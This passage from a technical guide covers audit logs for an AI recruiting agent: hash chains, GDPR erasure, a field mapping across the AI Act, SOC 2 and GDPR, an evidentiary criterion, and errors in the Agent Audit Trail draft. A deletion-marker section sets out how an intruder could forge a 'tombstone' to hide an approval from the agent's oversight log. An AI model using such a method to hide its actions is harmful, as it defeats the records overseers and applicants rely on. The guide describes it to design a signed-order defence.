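V can prevent both attacks by adding a long random value to the content before hashing it. It should use a different value for each item and store the value with the content, outside the chain. Once V destroys both, nobody can test guesses against the remaining hash.

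### Erasing content without breaking the chain

The simplest design keeps personal content out of the chain. A chained record would contain the time, the type of event, a random reference and the hash of the content. The CV, the findings and A-1042's identity would be in an ordinary database. To erase her data, V would delete the content and the random values, and E would delete the row that connects the reference to her. The chained records would not change, so every hash would still match.

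This does not necessarily make the remaining records anonymous. If E's applicant database still showed that it had rejected A-1042 at 10:32:05, the time alone could identify her record in the chain. E has to look at everything it still holds before concluding that the GDPR no longer applies.

Encryption helps with erasing data in backups and locked storage. V could encrypt each applicant's content with a separate key and destroy that key when the content must be erased. The encrypted file would remain but be unreadable. A single key for all of R-77 would not work, because destroying it would make all 120 applicants' data unreadable. V would also have to destroy every copy of the key, including those in backups. The GDPR does not mention this method, and the result is only as reliable as the encryption and V's control over the keys, so deletion is better where possible.

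Routine deletion can be simpler still. V could start a new chain every month, with the previous month's final hash in its first record. Once every record for February 2028 had reached its deletion date, V could delete that month's chain, keep only its final hash, and still verify the March chain. The oldest records would stay for up to a month longer than the newest ones, and V has to include that extra time in its retention period.

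### Could an intruder misuse a deletion marker?

Sharif's draft instead replaces an erased record with a deletion marker, called a "tombstone". The marker keeps the original identifier, time and previous hash, and adds the reason and date of deletion and the hash of the original record. The hash stored in the next record no longer matches the marker's content, so checking software compares it with the original hash kept in the marker and accepts the break.

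Suppose an intruder wants to hide the approval in record 2 of the three-record example. The intruder can:

1. delete the approval
2. insert a marker with the original time and the previous hash, 2914
3. copy 742 from record 3 and enter it as the original record's hash
4. give "gdpr_art17" as the reason

The software accepts the deletion because the marker and record 3 both contain 742. The draft does not require proof that anyone asked for erasure, or a signature from someone with authority to approve it. An intruder could therefore destroy evidence and make it look like a lawful deletion.

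An outside witness would not detect the deletion, because the log would still have three records and a final hash of 885. The draft keeps the original signature in the marker, but nobody can check it any more because it covers the deleted content. Comparing the log with a separate copy would reveal the deletion only if the intruder had not also put a marker in the copy.

The intruder could not use this method to replace REC-14's approval with one by REC-19, because the software makes the exception only for deletion markers. But the marker also states the original record's type, and the intruder could change that type from "decision" to "tool_call". An investigator might then not realise that an approval was missing.

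The draft is also inconsistent. Software following the draft's instructions for checking a chain would treat any mismatch as tampering, with no exception for markers, but software following its section on deletion would accept them. Two products could therefore follow the draft and report different results for the same log.

V can fix the main weakness by adding a signed deletion order to the end of the chain. The order would identify the record, its original hash, the request or schedule that led to the deletion, the legal ground and the person who approved it. It should cite A-1042's request by number and omit her name. The signing key should belong to someone who cannot edit the log, and checking software should reject any marker without a matching order.

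In the example, a lawful deletion would then add a fourth record, which the witness would see. E could also compare the orders in V's log with its own list of erasure requests and scheduled deletions. If the log contained 12 orders for March and E had authorised only 11, the comparison would identify the deletion to investigate. A dishonest manager with access to the signing key could still approve a false order, but the log would contain a signed record traceable to that manager's key.

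## A single record for all three sets of rules

If Vendor V keeps a single record for the AI Act, its SOC 2 auditor and GDPR requests, it avoids having three logs of the same events that might contradict one another. But V has to know which rule each field is for. Any field that V doesn't need for a rule or to answer a likely question just adds data to protect and delete.

### Which fields each set of rules calls for

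The table below uses three marks:

- **Required:** the text itself calls for this information in a log of this kind.
- **Inferred:** no text names the field, but V or employer E would struggle to meet the duty in brackets without it.
- **Good practice:** the field is useful, but V and E could meet their duties without it.

The numbers in brackets refer to AI Act articles, SOC 2 criteria and GDPR articles. The marks apply if V's agent is high-risk and V's SOC 2 examination covers its approval step.

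| Group | Field | AI Act | SOC 2 | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Agent and running copy | Inferred (12(2)) | Inferred (CC6.1) | Inferred (32) |
| Identity | Version set | Inferred (12(2)(a)) | Inferred (CC8.1) | Inferred (15(1)(h)) |
| Identity | Credential ID | Good practice | Inferred (CC6.2) | Good practice |
| Authority | Principal | Good practice | Good practice | Inferred (28) |
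| Authority | Delegation link | Inferred (72) | Inferred (CC6.3) | Inferred (28) |
| Authority | Accountable person | Good practice | Good practice | Good practice |
| Action | Event type | Required (12(1)) | Inferred (CC7.2) | Inferred (5(2)) |
| Action | Target and change | Inferred (12(2)(c)) | Inferred (CC6.3) | Inferred (32) |
| Action | Time | Inferred (12(2)) | Inferred (CC6.3) | Inferred (15(1)) |
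| Action | Result | Inferred (12(2)(c)) | Inferred (CC6.1) | Inferred (33(5)) |
| Decision | Proposal and alternatives | Inferred (12(2)(a)) | Good practice | Inferred (22) |
| Decision | Criteria version | Inferred (12(2)(a)) | Good practice | Inferred (15(1)(h)) |
| Decision | Findings | Inferred (72) | Good practice | Inferred (15(1)(h)) |
| Decision | Inputs and their versions | Inferred (72) | Good practice | Inferred (15(1)(h)) |
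| Review | Reviewer and role | Inferred (26(2)) | Inferred (CC6.3) | Inferred (22) |
| Review | Approval ID and time | Inferred (14) | Inferred (CC6.3) | Inferred (22) |
| Review | Screen and viewing time | Inferred (14) | Good practice | Inferred (22) |
| Review | Reviewer's reason | Inferred (86) | Good practice | Inferred (22) |
| Data | Person concerned | Inferred (86) | Inferred (CC6.3) | Inferred (15) |
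| Data | Register entry | Good practice | Good practice | Inferred (15(1)(a)) |
| Data | Recipients | Good practice | Inferred (P6.2) | Inferred (15(1)(c)) |
| Process link | Case identifier | Inferred (12(2)) | Good practice | Inferred (15(1)(a)) |
| Process link | Process step and control | Good practice | Inferred (CC6.3) | Good practice |
| Integrity | Record ID | Good practice | Inferred (CC6.3) | Good practice |
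| Integrity | Hash of previous record | Good practice | Good practice | Good practice |
| Integrity | Recorder | Good practice | Good practice | Good practice |

Of the 78 marks, only one is "required", 50 are inferences and 27 are good practice. The required mark is for identifying the event, because Article 12(1) of the AI Act calls for recording events and an entry that did not identify the event would hardly qualify. If a supplier presents a long list of log fields as mandatory under the AI Act, most of the list is probably the supplier's own inference.

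Some other systems would have more fields marked "required". For remote biometric identification, Article 12(3) would make the time, inputs and reviewer fields required, and V would need to add a field for the reference database. V would also have to record each disclosure if it added the privacy category to its SOC 2 examination.

The GDPR column has no "required" marks because E's register and its contract with V can hold what the GDPR requires in writing, and the log only has to refer to them.

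A few marks are debatable. The delegation link is marked as an inference from V's monitoring duty under the AI Act, but a provider whose agent never delegates could reasonably mark it as good practice. The accountable person is marked as good practice under all three sets of rules because the reviewer field already supports the duty to assign oversight to competent people.

### The completed record for A-1042

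The record below describes the change of applicant A-1042's status to "rejected", together with the decision and the review behind it.

```json
{
  "identity": {
    "agent": "V recruiting agent, copy SA-3108",
    "version_set": "code 5.8.2, model M-4.1, prompt 43, tools 17, policy 9",
    "credential_id": "T-9031"
  },
  "authority": {
    "principal": "Employer E",
    "delegation_link": "D-701",
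    "accountable_person": "HR-03"
  },
  "action": {
    "event_type": "change_status",
    "target_and_change": "APP-5521: under review -> rejected",
    "time": "2028-02-14T10:32:05+01:00",
    "result": "confirmed by E's database"
  },
  "decision": {
    "proposal": "reject (alternatives: interview, refer to recruiter)",
    "criteria_version": "R-77, version 3",
    "findings": "payroll experience: 26 months found, 36 required; other three criteria met",
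    "inputs": "CV version 2; degree check"
  },
  "review": {
    "reviewer": "REC-14, recruiter role active",
    "approval": "AP-60417, 10:31:48",
    "screen": "findings shown from 10:31:14; CV link not opened",
    "reason": "Not enough payroll experience"
  },
  "data": {
    "person": "A-1042",
    "register_entry": "entry 7, version 3",
    "recipients": "M (model calls); university (degree check)"
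  },
  "process_link": {
    "case_id": "APP-5521",
    "step_and_control": "HIRE-5 version 2; AC-07"
  },
  "integrity": {
    "record_id": "CH-88213",
    "previous_hash": "742",
    "recorder": "V's gateway"
  }
}
```

The hash comes from the toy calculation in the three-record chain.

V should store the record in separate parts, because personal content belongs outside the hash chain. Each part can then have its own deletion date, and V's software can assemble the record when someone with permission asks for it. An auditor who opened the record in March 2029 could still match the approval to the change through the random reference, but A-1042's name and the findings would be gone.

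### One question from each reader

A market surveillance authority might ask whether the agent that rejected A-1042 was the system V had assessed. Article 21 requires V to supply documents that demonstrate conformity, in a language the authority can easily understand, and to give the authority access to V's logs (*Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*, ai-act-law.eu).

The version set identifies prompt 43, so the authority can compare that prompt's text with V's technical documentation. If the documentation covers only prompt 42, V has to explain why the new prompt was not a substantial modification. The case and process step show that the agent was selecting candidates, which is what V sold it for. To check for discrimination, the authority would need the records of all 120 applicants.

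V's SOC 2 auditor might ask whether an authorised person approved the change before the agent made it. The record shows that REC-14, who held the recruiter role, approved it 17 seconds beforehand, so V's control worked. The auditor would not report the unopened CV as a deviation, because V promised its customers only that a person would approve the change, not that the person would review it carefully.

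A-1042 might ask why E rejected her and what part the software played. The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out the AI Act's right to an explanation. According to AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, this right matters only where the GDPR does not already entitle her to an explanation.

The unopened CV suggests that the approval was a formality, so the GDPR's right probably applies. Under either law, E can give her the agent's finding on payroll experience. E should also tell her that the recruiter approved the proposal after 34 seconds without opening the CV, because an explanation that mentioned only "human review" would misdescribe the software's role.

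### Janssen's test of what a record can prove

Janssen proposes a criterion for whether a record can prove a legal finding. It applies to yes-or-no findings about particular events and how they relate, such as whether an authorised person approved a rejection before the agent carried it out. A record can prove such a finding only if it contains the legal category of the events and the relation on which the answer depends.

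Suppose each entry in V's log gives only a date and the text "SA-3108 sent file, permitted". On Monday the file was A-1042's certificate, and on Tuesday it was a blank form. Personal data left V's systems only on Monday, but the log can't show this because it doesn't record which file was sent.

Both parts of the criterion are necessary. Without the relation, the log could show that a recruiter approved something and that the agent rejected A-1042, but not that the approval was for that rejection. If the log connected AP-60417 to the rejection but left out the category, it couldn't rule out that the person who clicked was a trainee with no authority to approve anything.

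Janssen applies the criterion to four findings, which he calls determinations. For each, he starts from a bare log of what happened, when, and whether the system permitted it. The last two columns of the table apply the same findings to A-1042's record.

| Finding | What a bare log lacks | Relevant fields in A-1042's record | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | The kind of data and the kind of destination | Register entry; recipients | Yes, if V's list of approved tools marks company M and the university as outside |
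| Could a person intervene? | The person's authority and the time available | Reviewer and role; screen and viewing time | Yes before the status change, but hardly in the two seconds between the change and the email |
| Did an information barrier hold? | Whether information from a restricted source reached the output | Inputs and their versions | Only partly answerable |
| Was delegated authority valid when the agent used it? | Scope, expiry and revocation at that moment | Delegation link; time | Yes, because D-701 ran until 18:00, covered status changes after approval, and nobody had revoked it |

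The record passes three of the four tests, but only if the reader also has the list of approved tools, the stored version of the approval screen, or D-701 and any record of its revocation, depending on the test. Janssen's criterion allows this because it does not prescribe a format and accepts a "functionally equivalent form", but V must keep those documents for as long as it keeps the record.

### The information barrier

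Janssen illustrates the barrier with two agents in one organisation. Agent A is allowed to read a deal room, a store of confidential documents about a planned transaction. Agent B is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. Checking each action separately reveals no violation, because a breach occurs only if information from the deal room ends up in B's message.

A bare log would show that A read a document and that B later sent a message, which is grounds for suspicion but not proof. To settle the question, the record has to label the deal room as restricted, label the trading desk as a place the deal room's contents must not reach, and trace B's message back to its sources.

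How much the record must contain depends on how strictly the organisation defines the barrier. Under the strictest definition, B's messages must be the same whatever the deal room contains. A log of one run generally cannot show this, because it does not record what B would have sent if the contents had been different. It is more practical to mark restricted information and track it from step to step, which a single detailed record can support.

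E might need a similar barrier between sickness records and recruitment. Suppose A-1042 once worked for E, and E's personnel agent used her sickness record to write a note saying "attendance concerns". If the recruiting agent read that note, the note should be listed among the inputs. But an entry that just said "note" would look harmless unless another record linked it to the sickness record, and that other record might belong to a different supplier.

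A-1042's record lists only her CV and the degree check. If that list is complete, the record supports the claim that the barrier held. Janssen accepts that even a well-labelled record can miss information that is held in a model's internal state, loses its source in a summary, or is read by a person on one screen and typed into another.

### How much weight the criterion can bear

Janssen claims only that the criterion is necessary. A record can contain the right categories and relations and still be false, for example if someone labelled a sickness file as "general correspondence". Software may also assign the wrong legal category by mistake. V should therefore record facts, such as the file's location and type, and keep the legal labels in a table that a lawyer can correct.

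Janssen acknowledges that the criterion may be obvious, since nobody can read information that is not there. Its practical value depends on how many companies now rely on logs that lack the categories and relations, a number the paper does not measure.

Janssen's criterion also excludes fairness and non-discrimination, which may be what A-1042 cares about most, because they depend on a pattern of decisions rather than one event. It excludes robustness, transparency and explainability too. E's record could answer all four questions even if E had discriminated against her.

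Janssen plans to test the criterion with three panels of specialists in fields such as data protection, audit and AI assurance. Every panel would consider the same cases but receive a different record:

| Panel | Record |
|---|---|
| A | Log of actions, times and permissions |
| B | The same log, with links showing what came from what |
| C | The log, the links and the legal categories |

Participants can answer "yes", "no" or "cannot determine from this record". Janssen expects panel C to do best on questions that depend on a relation, followed by B and then A. If panel A did as well as panel C on those questions, he would consider the criterion false or trivial. He has not yet recruited the panels, so there are no results.

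### What agent frameworks log by default

In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) report deploying agents to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product in the United States. A US lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered.

They report that most agent frameworks, the ready-made software for building agents, produce logs good enough for debugging. In their deployment, none produced a record of each decision that could support the lender's stated reasons, so the team had to build that part itself.

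The logs mainly lacked a case identifier, so an auditor who started from an applicant's case could not reliably find the tool calls that had led to the outcome. After the team required the identifier for every tool call, internal auditors could reconstruct the calls from it alone. But every existing tool had to be changed and retested, so V would save money by requiring the identifier before it builds or buys a tool.

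Guda and colleagues also found that they had to record the messages between agents as well as the model calls. In their system, one agent retrieved documents, another assessed them and a third combined the results, so the record of a single model call could not show which document had contributed which factor.

Another failure shows a limit of the criteria field in A-1042's record. The lender's compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score. A reviewer had not yet approved the new policy for the agent's document store, so the agent kept applying the old one. Internal auditors discovered this, not the system's own monitoring.

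A version number would have shown which policy the agent used, but not that the policy was out of date. V could prevent the same problem by storing the start and expiry dates of each version of E's criteria. A search could then find every decision made under expired criteria.

Access reviews at the lender also found that the agents' accounts had permissions that no role justified. Nobody had misused the extra permissions, but the auditors still counted this as a control failure. Action records show only what an agent did, so V also needs the tool list and policy in the version set to show what its agent was able to do.

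Guda and colleagues prove that a check starting from the case identifier can determine whether a case met five control conditions. The proof assumes, among other things, that every tool call and model call passes through the controlled route, that permissions and policy labels are correct, and that nobody has altered the log. They note that a case may contain a wrong decision even if it can be fully reconstructed.

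These findings come from one deployment, described by people who worked on it. The institution's records are confidential, and the paper does not name the frameworks or state how many there were. The accompanying software runs on invented data and did not produce the findings. The study is therefore good evidence that default logs can be inadequate, but not of how often they are. It also concerns US credit law, although assessing people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use under the AI Act.

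### The Agent Audit Trail field list

V could start from a published format instead of designing its own. Sharif's draft, the Agent Audit Trail, has 12 mandatory fields and 15 optional ones, plus details for each type of action. The table compares the draft's fields with A-1042's record.

| Group | Closest fields in the draft | What A-1042's record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | `agent_id`, `agent_version`; optional `model_id` | Credential ID; prompt, tool and policy versions in every record |
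| Authority | Recipient, task and limits when one agent delegates to another | Principal; the recruiter's original grant; accountable person |
| Action | `action_type`, `action_detail`, `outcome`, `timestamp`, `record_phase` | Readable old and new values |
| Decision | Decision type; optional policy reference, confidence and number of alternatives | Which alternatives; findings; document versions |
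| Review | Optional `human_override`; escalation to a person | Who approved an unchanged proposal; role; screen and viewing time |
| Data | Optional `jurisdiction` | Person; register entry; recipients |
| Process link | `session_id` | Case identifier; process step and control |
| Integrity | `record_id`, `parent_record_id`, `prev_hash`; optional signature, outside timestamp and `recording_component` | Nothing |

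The remaining mandatory field, `trust_level`, shows how thoroughly someone has verified the agent's identity, from L0 (no verification) to L4 (continuous monitoring). V could add it, but the levels come from another draft by Sharif, so an outsider would have to read both drafts.

The draft is strongest on integrity. A-1042's record adds nothing to it there, but integrity is also where the rules require the least. The draft has much less on authority, personal data and business processes. By Janssen's criterion, a log with only the mandatory fields could not establish whether the recruiter's authority was valid, because none of those fields records who gave the instruction.

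V could put the missing fields in `action_detail`, since the draft recommends that other software preserve fields it does not recognise, but that software still could not interpret them. Findings, like tool parameters, would have to go into a separate store.

The draft's example also breaks the draft's rule that a session identifier must be a UUID, a standard identifier made of hexadecimal digits. The identifier in the example begins "sess-29mar". V should test any software based on the draft with V's own data instead of relying on the example.

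### Errors in the draft's legal mapping

The draft includes a list that matches its features to laws and standards. V should not copy it into a compliance document.

| Claim in the draft | What the source provides |
|---|---|
| The high-risk logging duty takes effect in August 2026 | It applies from 2 December 2027 to systems such as V's |
| Article 12 sets the minimum retention period | Articles 19 and 26(6) do |
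| High-risk systems in general must record the "period of each use" | Article 12(3)(a) requires this only for remote biometric identification |
| Article 12(2) requires logs to follow recognised standards | It lists the purposes of logging and does not mention standards |
| Article 72 concerns giving logs to authorities | It concerns monitoring after sale, while Article 21 covers access to logs |
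| ISO/IEC 24970 covers life cycle processes | It covers AI system logging |
| prEN 18229-1 is a transparency standard | It also contains the logging requirements written for the AI Act |
| A tamper-evident trail satisfies CC7.2 | CC7.2 also requires someone to look for anomalies and analyse them |

The date was correct when Sharif published the first version in March 2026. The amending regulation (full text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) took effect on 27 July. The revised draft appeared 23 days later and still gave the old date. A customer who relied on that date might think V was already breaking the law.

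The draft cites Article 12(1) and, in its checklist, Article 12(3) as the source of the retention period. Neither paragraph sets a retention period in the European Commission's text. Article 19 sets the six-month minimum for providers (SpringLex, *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*, 2024). A deployer who read only Article 12 might conclude that only providers must keep logs.

The biometric error could do more harm to a log's design. The checklist applies all four biometric items to agents in general and matches the "reference database", which in the Act might be a collection of faces, to the agent's identifier, version and model. V could fill in every field and believe it had met a legal minimum without considering which events reveal a risk to applicants.

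The draft misdescribes both logging standards, so its claim to support them is not evidence that it meets their requirements. V would have to compare its fields with the standards. The errors do not affect the draft's hash calculation or its distinction between records written before and after an action, so V can still use those parts, with the corrections to deletion markers described earlier.

An internet-draft is not an adopted standard. The IETF's page for Sharif's March version lists it as an individual's document, with no publication stream and no recorded consensus. "Standards Track" is only its intended status. The August version expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new one replaces it, and according to its own notice, people may cite it only as "work in progress".

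Following the draft therefore gives V no presumption of conformity under the AI Act, and a SOC 2 auditor would treat it as a control that V chose. If V promises customers that its logs follow the draft, the contract should name the version. `record_phase` became mandatory only in August, so a log that met every requirement in March would fail the current version.
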